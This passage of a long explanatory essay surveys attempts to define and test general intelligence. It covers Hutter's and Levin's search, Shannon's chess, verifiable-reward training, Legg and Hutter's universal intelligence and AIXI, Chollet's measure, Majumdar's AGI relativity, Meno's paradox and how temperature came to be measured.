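steps, where d and c depend on the program but not on the input. The bound holds for every program that qualifies, including those that nobody has discovered. The textbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes roughly n³ steps, for example, and mathematicians know one that takes roughly n²·⁸¹. If there is a provably correct method that takes n² log n, Hutter's algorithm already matches it, give or take the factor of 5 and the constants.

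The algorithm starts from a formal specification, which may be a slow program that gives the right answers. It spends a tenth of the computer's time listing all the proofs in a formal system of logic. Whenever a proof shows that a program meets the specification and keeps within a stated time limit, the algorithm adds that program to a list. It spends another tenth calculating the listed programs' time limits for the given input, and the remaining eight tenths running whichever program has the lowest limit found so far.

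These steps require more than an exactly stated problem. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) says that Hutter calls a problem well-defined if its solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that a computer can calculate quickly. He needs proofs about whole programs instead of the checker for individual answers that McCarthy needed. He writes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

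The constants make the algorithm useless in practice. The main part of c is 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, where L is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program is correct and fast. Even a 1,000-bit proof would make c more than 10³⁰² steps, and proofs about real programs are much longer. Hutter notes that someone who uses the algorithm repeatedly has to run these steps only the first time, but even that would take too long to finish.

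So for problems that meet Hutter's conditions, stating the problem exactly is enough to solve it in principle. For large enough inputs, his algorithm takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that provably works. But it could not factor a 600-digit number in a practical amount of time.

### Chess with an unlimited computer

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the same kind of exhaustive search as Newman and estimated its size. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give more than 10¹⁰⁶. Faster machines barely help. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern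 processors and 100,000 cores would make the search about 10⁸ times faster, which takes only eight zeros off the number of years.

Perfect chess was impractical and legal chess was trivial, so Shannon changed the specification to skilful chess. This required a rough score for positions, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small amounts for things like the number of moves available. His program would look a few moves ahead and choose the move that led to the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. The numbers were not in the rules of chess. Shannon took the piece values from the maxims of good players and made up some of the smaller ones himself. The rough score provided a measure of partial success, which McCarthy's search lacked, because it could rise a little at a time, while an exact evaluation has only three values, for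 won, drawn and lost.

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, draws a different lesson from chess. He thinks researchers should first ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Shannon could answer this question for chess in 1950. Even so, it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot answer the question is confused about what the program has to do.

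His example is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly argued that there must be a person inside. But he also claimed to show that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. He was missing the idea of searching through the possible moves, and having better gears would not have helped him find it.

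Yudkowsky's question helps expose empty definitions. He imagines someone who defines the ideal chess program as one that always plays the move with the greatest goodness, and who gives goodness a mathematical symbol. This person still couldn't write the part of the program that calculates goodness, and no amount of computing power would help. Defining AGI as "a system that responds intelligently to any situation" fails in the same way. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is the best-known attempt to avoid this problem.

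The argument is less convincing as advice about the order of discovery. Yudkowsky says that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power definitely cannot solve it with less. That is true of programs, because whatever runs on a laptop would also run on an infinite computer. But builders can find a working program by trial and error, and it would solve the problem on an infinite computer too, even if they don't understand how it works. Natural selection produced thinking without starting from a solution that required unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky also lists some dangers of his method. Nobody can run a program that needs infinite computing power, so errors in it are more likely to survive, and a researcher can simplify away the part that was confusing. He regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign.

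### Whether finding is really harder than checking

Factoring looks much harder than multiplication, but there may be a fast method that no one has found. The general form of this doubt is the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

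If the answer is yes, Levin's search is already a quick method for factoring in this mathematical sense, though its constant factor would make it too slow to use. If the answer is no, some problems with quick checkers have no quick method that works in every case, but factoring might not be one of them.

Neither answer to the P versus NP question would settle much about general intelligence. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out fast methods that solve certain problems for every input, however long, but people don't have such methods either. A delivery company can plan good routes without finding the shortest ones, and an intelligent machine could also settle for good solutions. A proof that P and NP are equal would help someone who already had a quick way to check whether a program is generally intelligent, but it would not provide that check.

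### Training on what a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models by rewarding them for success on tasks that a computer can check. With a checker, developers can train a model even when they don't know how to write the program themselves. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, and the checker marks each one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with other problems.

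This still amounts to generating candidates and testing them. But McCarthy's machine started with no knowledge and did not adjust its search after failures, whereas a language model starts with what it has learned from human writing, and each round of training changes what it tries next.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made a general claim about this in 2025, when he worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He listed five conditions that make a task verifiable:

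- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes a few seconds at most
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the checker can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them

His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can quickly verify that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon scores slightly better, so the problem meets all five conditions.

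Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's account of the method, points to rising scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests. It also reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad result is slightly at odds with Wei's claim, because the contest asks for written proofs, which a grader can't check against an answer key. Perhaps the skills a model learns on checkable problems carry over to problems that are harder to check, or the developers also found ways to reward good proofs.

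The failed attempt to build Symphony in 2026 fits the claim better. Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, but it is much harder to test whether a large program for managing other programs does its job than whether a function returns the right number.

Wei also observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he notes, a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The well-known benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

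Factoring is a better test of Wei's claim, because it meets the first four conditions perfectly but fails the fifth. Multiplying 2 by 4025 gives a product only one short of 8051, but this guess is no closer to the factors 83 and 97 than any other wrong answer. Wei suggests averaging passes and failures over many problems to get a graded score. A developer could do this by training a model on short numbers first, but a method that works for four digits may be hopeless for 600. Wei could reply that factoring such long numbers is not "possible to solve". But if he means only that AI will never manage it, no result could count against his prediction.

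A checker can also accept a wrong program if it leaves out part of what the program must do. In Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), Wayne gives the example of a programmer who wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and tests that it returns 3 for the list 1, 3, 2. A function that ignores minus signs passes this test, although it would return 5 for a list containing −5 and 2. A training process that relied on this test would reward this function and a correct one equally. The task is simple enough that a full specification is easy to write. Wayne's requires that the answer be in the list and that no number in the list be larger.

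### A checker for general intelligence

Suppose we define a generally intelligent system as one that does at least as well as a typical person at every task. A single clear failure shows that a system does not qualify, but no finite number of successes shows that it does. Testing whether one of Turing's machines is silent has the same limitation. McCarthy's search needs a test that can confirm a correct answer, so it could not identify a general intelligence under this definition, even with unlimited computing power.

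A fixed exam avoids this problem. If the exam has 10,000 tasks and a computer can mark them all, passing it is a well-defined problem, and trying every program will eventually produce one that passes. But that program might be a list of 10,000 answers, like the table of conversations that Shannon and McCarthy imagined. The examiner can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret and drawing new ones at random. A high score is then good statistical evidence of how the program would do on tasks the examiner never set. Someone still has to decide which tasks to draw from and how often each kind should come up, and people who disagree about what general intelligence is will disagree about those choices.

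Many of the tasks would be hard to mark anyway. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to evaluate. McCarthy ended his paper by warning that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. His example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether their answer could be better. Raising a child and running a company are both problems of this kind.

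None of this prevents anyone from building a general intelligence. Developers can train a system on thousands of tasks that have checkers, even without a checker for generality, and then see what else it can do. But to know when they have finished, they need a checker for generality or a substitute.

Lamport faced a small version of this difficulty when he wanted a program to align mathematical formulas the way the user intended. He knew that nobody could specify exactly what a user intended, so he wrote six alignment rules instead. The rules were easy to code but hard to debug, because it was hard to foresee how they would interact. The finished program sometimes gets the alignment wrong, but he says it works much better than it would have without the rules. Someone writing a checker for general intelligence would face a similar problem, made harder because people agree far less often about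 whether a machine is intelligent than about whether a formula is straight.

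## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and what they solve

Anyone who writes a test of general intelligence has to choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to settle both choices with mathematics. Their test includes every task a computer could set, and a task counts for more if a shorter program can set it.

According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that most amount to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that phrase into a formula piece by piece.

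### From a phrase to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and switch to guessing none or two. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that turns the history so far into a next action, so it can be a person pressing keys or a program.

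The definition also needs a measure of success, but which of two agents is more successful can depend on how many rounds are counted. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another might explore for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earn 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter avoid that choice by allowing only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's success in an environment μ, written V(μ), is the total reward it can expect there, which lies between 0 and 1.

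The definition's "wide range of environments" is every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes games of chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be scored as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

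They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. If K(μ) is the complexity of an environment μ, its weight is 2 to the power of −K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is the sum over all the environments:

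Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learning program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

The formula rewards choices that are good bets, even if they turn out badly. In the paper's example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to answer "Yes", but doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say "No" and survive.

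The appeal to Occam's razor is open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. Some weighting is still necessary, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Weights over an infinite list of environments must also eventually become tiny for their total to be finite. But neither fact determines which environments should get the most weight.

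### The agent with the highest score

Suppose someone draws an environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and puts an agent into it without revealing which one it is. The agent's average reward over such draws is proportional to its universal intelligence.

With only two environments, it is easy to work out what the agent should do. Suppose a 2-bit program rewards the agent for pressing the left button and a 3-bit program rewards it for pressing the right button. The first environment has twice the weight, so the agent should press left first. Getting no reward rules out that environment, so the agent should press right from then on.

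AIXI does the same with every computable environment at once. Before each action, it adjusts the weights according to how well each environment would have predicted the history so far. It works through all the ways the future could go and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It sometimes tries an unpromising action because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. The definition needs no separate theory of learning or planning, because both follow from maximising expected total reward.

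Legg and Hutter's measure is the best case for the claim that defining intelligence solves it, at least in principle, because the formula determines the ideal agent, much as the rules of chess determine perfect play. But the solution came before the definition. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking of agents that he had constructed to match AIXI's equations, so it is no surprise that AIXI is the ideal agent under that measure.

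### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the short programs and checking which ones produce it. Some of them never finish, and as with Turing's silent machines, no method can always tell which. Suppose a researcher has a 100-bit program for an environment, and a 60-bit candidate is still running after a year. The researcher knows the complexity is at most 100 bits but can't tell whether it is as low as 60.

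Both the measure and AIXI depend on these complexities, so no computer can calculate either exactly, even with unlimited time. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) investigated whether a computer could at least approach AIXI. They argued that an ideal agent is useless for practical research unless it is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses so that they eventually come as close as one likes to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when that has happened.

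AIXI in its standard form is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and it can be impossible to establish that they do. Another is that the usual formula for future reward includes only futures in which the environment goes on forever. Leike and Hutter avoided the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and the second by calculating future reward one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable.

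A computer with unlimited time could approach a slightly imperfect version of AIXI, but nobody would know when to stop the computation and use its first move, whereas Newman's chess routine would finish. If solving a problem in principle means having a procedure that finishes on an unlimited computer, AIXI doesn't solve intelligence in principle. It does so only under a looser standard, where the procedure's guesses must improve but there need not be a way to tell when they are good enough.

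The definition therefore gives every agent one precise score once the programming language is fixed, but no procedure can compute that score. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they offer a definition, not a practical test.

Legg and Hutter defend separating the definition of intelligence from tests for it by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept properly and then keep improving the tests.

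### Changing the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the one chosen to measure complexity is the *reference machine*. Suppose that only three environments exist, and that two agents, A and B, earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
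|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125, or about 0.256. B's is about 0.241, so A is more intelligent.

In another language, the first environment might take 3 bits and the second 2. B then scores 0.303 to A's 0.169, although both agents behave as before. A is good at the first environment and B at the other two, and the choice of language determined which counted for more.

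Kolmogorov complexity hardly depends on the choice of programming language. An interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so changing the language adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity. Ten extra bits make no practical difference to the complexity of a million-bit file, but they divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

An infinite sequence that is random according to one reference machine is random according to all of them, because a fixed number of extra bits makes no difference in the long run. The comparison between randomness and intelligence fails here, because an agent's rank can change with the reference machine. Legg and Hutter knew this, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

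Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect of the reference machine can be if its choice is unrestricted. (A universal prior gives every computable environment some weight.) They start with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward from then on if the agent does anything else. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, and so a very large weight.

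An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn a reward above some small threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99 per cent, so it expects less than 0.01 from any other action. Experience can't correct this belief, because an agent that never acts sees the same thing whether or not the punishment exists. Leike and Hutter call these weights a *dogmatic prior*.

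It follows that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum intelligence when measured with another. Any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, also scores very close to the maximum on some machine.

AIXI can also fail at simple tasks. If the dogmatic prior favours a method that predicts every third digit of a sequence of zeros and ones and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas guessing by coin toss would be right half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

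Leike and Hutter proved that comparing agents only when one does at least as well as the other in every environment does not avoid the problem. Such a lead would survive any change of weights, but no agent has one when all computable environments are included. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards it for doing exactly what it does and penalises a rival at the first point where their behaviour differs, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere.

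Researchers can make AIXI less dogmatic by having it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that has to try actions it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Improving the agent also doesn't fix the measure, which still ranks agents differently on different machines.

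The punishing machine is contrived, and sensible people would not choose it, but nobody has found a neutral way to decide which machines are sensible. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural weighting from how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine can simulate an ordinary one with a short program. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine meets that requirement, because it needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. Also requiring that the ordinary machine can simulate the chosen one with a short program would exclude more machines, but somebody would still have to decide which machine is ordinary.

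Legg and Hutter's formula is an achievement because it reduces the examiner's decisions to one. But a person still has to choose the reference machine, and that choice determines which tasks matter most.

### Versions that a computer can run

In 2011, Legg and Veness built a test from the definition, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test generates environments by writing programs at random, symbol by symbol. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so the sample reflects the weights without anyone calculating an environment's complexity. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

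The test uses a variant of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and adds an instruction that produces random values. It discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in one round, which removes about a tenth of them. It also runs every program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

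Anyone with a computer can repeat this procedure, so AIQ is an operational definition. Legg and Veness used it to score several artificial agents in trials of different lengths. They could compare two versions of one agent by running both on the same sample of environments, so that neither benefited from easier ones. The test can rank programs that learn small abstract games from rewards, but a score doesn't establish general intelligence, because most short BF programs have little in common with real settings such as kitchens or courtrooms.

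They acknowledged that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logic would favour logical agents. The best complex reference machine would resemble the real world, with each kind of problem coming up as often as it does in life, but building one would require a detailed account of the world and of those frequencies. They chose BF because it was simple, and hoped that its effect on the results would not ruin the test.

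An earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, uses letter puzzles like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. To make the calculation possible, he used Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Hutter wrote that, as far as they knew, the C-Test was the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test. They objected that the person taking it only watches a pattern and can't change what happens next, as an agent in the world does.

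### How much a system starts with

Shannon and McCarthy's lookup table could score very high on universal intelligence if it covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this result. They write that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, disagreed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a system's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence if programmers built the skill in or produced it with unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks.

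Chollet's formula compares three quantities for each task. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the shortest program for the training examples. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. *Experience* is the relevant information it received in training, measured on the same scale. Chollet divides the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over different courses of training and all the tasks.

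Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and the training examples leave 40 of those bits unexplained, so the difficulty is 0.4. One system starts with 10 relevant bits and picks up another 10 in training. Its priors and experience add up to 0.2, so its result is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2. A system that contained the whole solution from the start gets 0.4 ÷ 1, or 0.4, however well it performs.

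Chollet's definition handles the lookup table better, but it requires more decisions from the person applying it. They have to specify the range of tasks, the value of each task, the skill level that counts as success, the likelihood of each course of training and the programming language used to measure program lengths. Chollet wanted a measure of human-like intelligence, so he could choose tasks that matter to people without claiming to be neutral. His formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. ARC, the set of puzzles he published with the formula, is a practical substitute.

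The computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. A system in this position has limited processing power, has to act before it has considered everything, and may meet a problem that nobody prepared it for. AIXI is not intelligent in Wang's sense, because it has unlimited computing power.

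Legg and Hutter object that the condition of limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the highly capable machines built with it were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

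The rat is a good objection to ranking minds by efficiency, but not to Wang's definition, which the rat would meet. Wang argues that intelligence is necessary because knowledge and resources are limited. A chess player who could see every line to the end would have no use for judgement, which is what most people admire in a grandmaster. If Wang is right, following Yudkowsky's advice to begin by imagining unlimited computing power would remove what researchers are trying to explain.

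Wang's definition is less useful for deciding whether a machine has reached general intelligence, because it has no scale for comparing the systems that meet it. A mouse and a mathematician both meet it, since both adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

### What can be proved about testing for AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes the missing choices in the definition. He calls an agent an AGI only relative to a stated set of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance, and limits on time, computing power and other resources. Given those choices, an AGI must satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires the agent to reach a minimum score on all but a small, stated share of randomly drawn tasks. Others require it to benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

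He then argues that no program can always tell from an agent's code whether the agent is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend on what a program does and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly identify which ones have it in every case.

Nobody can always tell from a program's code whether it is an AGI. We can take a program that everyone agrees is an AGI and add an opening routine that runs a Turing machine and waits for it to output "Yes". The new program behaves as an AGI if the machine eventually outputs "Yes", and otherwise waits forever and does nothing. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs are AGIs could therefore always tell whether a Turing machine will ever output "Yes", and Turing proved that nobody can.

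Majumdar explicitly assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, that being an AGI depends only on behaviour, and that at least one agent qualifies and one fails. But his definition also includes a budget, and Rice's theorem is about programs with no time limit. With a finite list of tasks and an enforced time limit, an examiner could run every test and stop any program that overran. The program waiting for a silent machine would run out of time and fail. The theorem does not apply in that setting, although running every test might take too long to be practical.

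Even where the theorem holds, it has little effect on tests that sample behaviour. It rules out a method that is right about every possible program, but an examiner who accepts a small risk of error doesn't need one. Suppose the examiner draws 300 tasks at random, without looking at the agent's code, and the agent passes them all. An agent that fails at least 1 per cent of tasks would pass all 300 no more than about 5 per cent of the time.

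Majumdar separately argues against sampling, claiming that an examiner who doesn't know the task probabilities can do no better than guess in the worst case, however many tasks they sample. He compares a situation in which the agent satisfies the breadth condition with one that adds a rare task the agent fails. A sample may not include that task, and then the examiner can't tell the two situations apart.

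His proof does not establish this for large samples. If the agent fails 10 per cent of tasks in the second situation and none in the first, a sample of 100 tasks from the second will contain at least one failure more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The examiner has difficulty only when the two failure rates lie close together on either side of the pass mark, as pollsters do when an election is close. Reliably telling 4.9 per cent from 5.1 per cent would take over 100,000 tasks, and no fixed number is enough for every borderline case.

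He also overstates how fragile an AGI's status is. He says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can remove that status, but in his proof he shifts more probability onto a failed task than the definition allows for failures. If an AGI may fail 5 per cent of tasks, his shift exceeds 5 per cent. A smaller shift is enough if the agent already fails almost 5 per cent of tasks, but an agent that fails less often can tolerate some change.

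The sample still has to come from the right tasks. Passing 300 random BF games shows very little about how an agent would run a household, and a larger sample of them would not help. Majumdar is right that a claim to have built an AGI is incomplete until someone states the tasks and how often each comes up.

He concludes that an AI cannot improve itself indefinitely if it must certify each new version as an AGI. That follows only if the certificate must be infallible. An AI could test the new version on randomly drawn tasks and estimate its failure rate, as a human examiner would.

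## Defining a thing before there is a theory of it

An examiner who draws tasks at random must first decide which tasks to draw from, and that seems to require knowing what general intelligence is. Plato wrote about this kind of difficulty in the *Meno*, where Socrates and a visitor named Meno try to define virtue. After several failures, Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people don't need to inquire into what they already know and can't inquire into what they don't, because they don't know what to look for.

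In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, the philosopher Gail Fine finds two objections in Meno's paradox. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one is that people who don't know what they're looking for have nothing to aim at, and the other is that they can't recognise it when they find it. Both objections work against someone who has no beliefs at all about the thing. If you have no idea where a friend lives or how to find out, you can't search for the house, and you could walk past it without noticing. But people who inquire into something usually have some true beliefs about it, and Fine thinks those are enough to start from. The reviewer suspects that this answer is too easy, because Meno seems to have known already that true belief and knowledge are different.

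Plato's own illustration is a geometry lesson, which Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints in translation. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy doubles the side, which gives 16 square feet instead of 8. He then tries three feet, which gives 9. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy works out that a square built on it has an area of 8. The boy didn't know the answer at the start, but he knew it had to double the area, so he could reject his wrong guesses.

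Nobody has an equally good test for virtue, and general intelligence falls somewhere in between. Everyone agrees that people have it and pocket calculators don't, which gives researchers a target but only partly answers the objection about recognition. A machine that could do everything people do would be easy to recognise as intelligent, but people would disagree about one that could prove theorems and not run a shop. The starting beliefs also have to be true, and what Newell and his colleagues expected of chess machines turned out to be false.

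Socrates also shows how to continue without a definition. He would rather settle what virtue is before asking whether anyone can teach it, but Meno is impatient, so Socrates argues from the hypothesis that if virtue is knowledge, people can teach it. Arguments about AGI can also start from a hypothesis about what it is. For example, if AGI means a machine that can do any office job, employers will want to use it. That conclusion may not hold if AGI means Deutsch's creator of explanations, which might refuse the work.

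### Whether a correct definition can be news

The philosopher C. H. Langford stated the paradox of analysis in a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore. Suppose someone defines a brother as a male sibling. If the two expressions mean the same thing, the definition seems to mean only that a brother is a brother. If they don't, it is false. By the same reasoning, a definition of intelligence would either be uninformative or describe something other than intelligence.

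The usual reply is that people can follow a rule without being able to state it. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but most could not say why. A grammarian who states the rule tells them something new, even though they have always followed it. In the same way, a correct definition of intelligence could teach something to people who already use the word correctly.

This removes the worry that a correct definition must be empty, but it doesn't bring anyone much closer to building a machine. The grammarian's rule describes which phrases English speakers accept but doesn't explain how their brains produce them. The reply also depends on there being one rule to find. People may follow several rules when they call things intelligent, and those rules may conflict.

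### How temperature became a number

People could tell hot from cold long before they had a theory of heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how they learned to measure temperature as a number.

Thermometer makers marked their scales at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the boiling point turned out to be unreliable. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to standardize thermometers. At the time, the boiling points marked on even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Experimenters got a steadier mark by putting the thermometer in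 the steam, at standard pressure, instead of in the water.

That established two fixed points, but thermometers still gave different readings between those points. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes, reproduces Chang's figures for three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To know which is right, an experimenter has to know how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, and measuring that expansion requires an accurate thermometer.

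De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to halfway. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between the two points, halfway was 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But the method assumes that a degree of warming takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and a rival theory implied that they were cooler. A true theory would have shown which thermometer was accurate, but nobody could test the theories without already knowing that.

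In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers *of the same type* agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a crystal mercury thermometer read 360.5 and an ordinary glass one read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This test required hardly any theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Regnault still used mercury thermometers in his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the connecting tubes, because there was so little air there that their errors made little difference.

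He had given physicists an air thermometer consistent enough to work with, though he had not proved that air thermometers were right. The readings of a thermometer filled with a different gas diverged from those of the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. Thomson and Joule's experiments connected that scale to gas thermometers, and physicists could then use the theory to correct the thermometers that had helped establish it.

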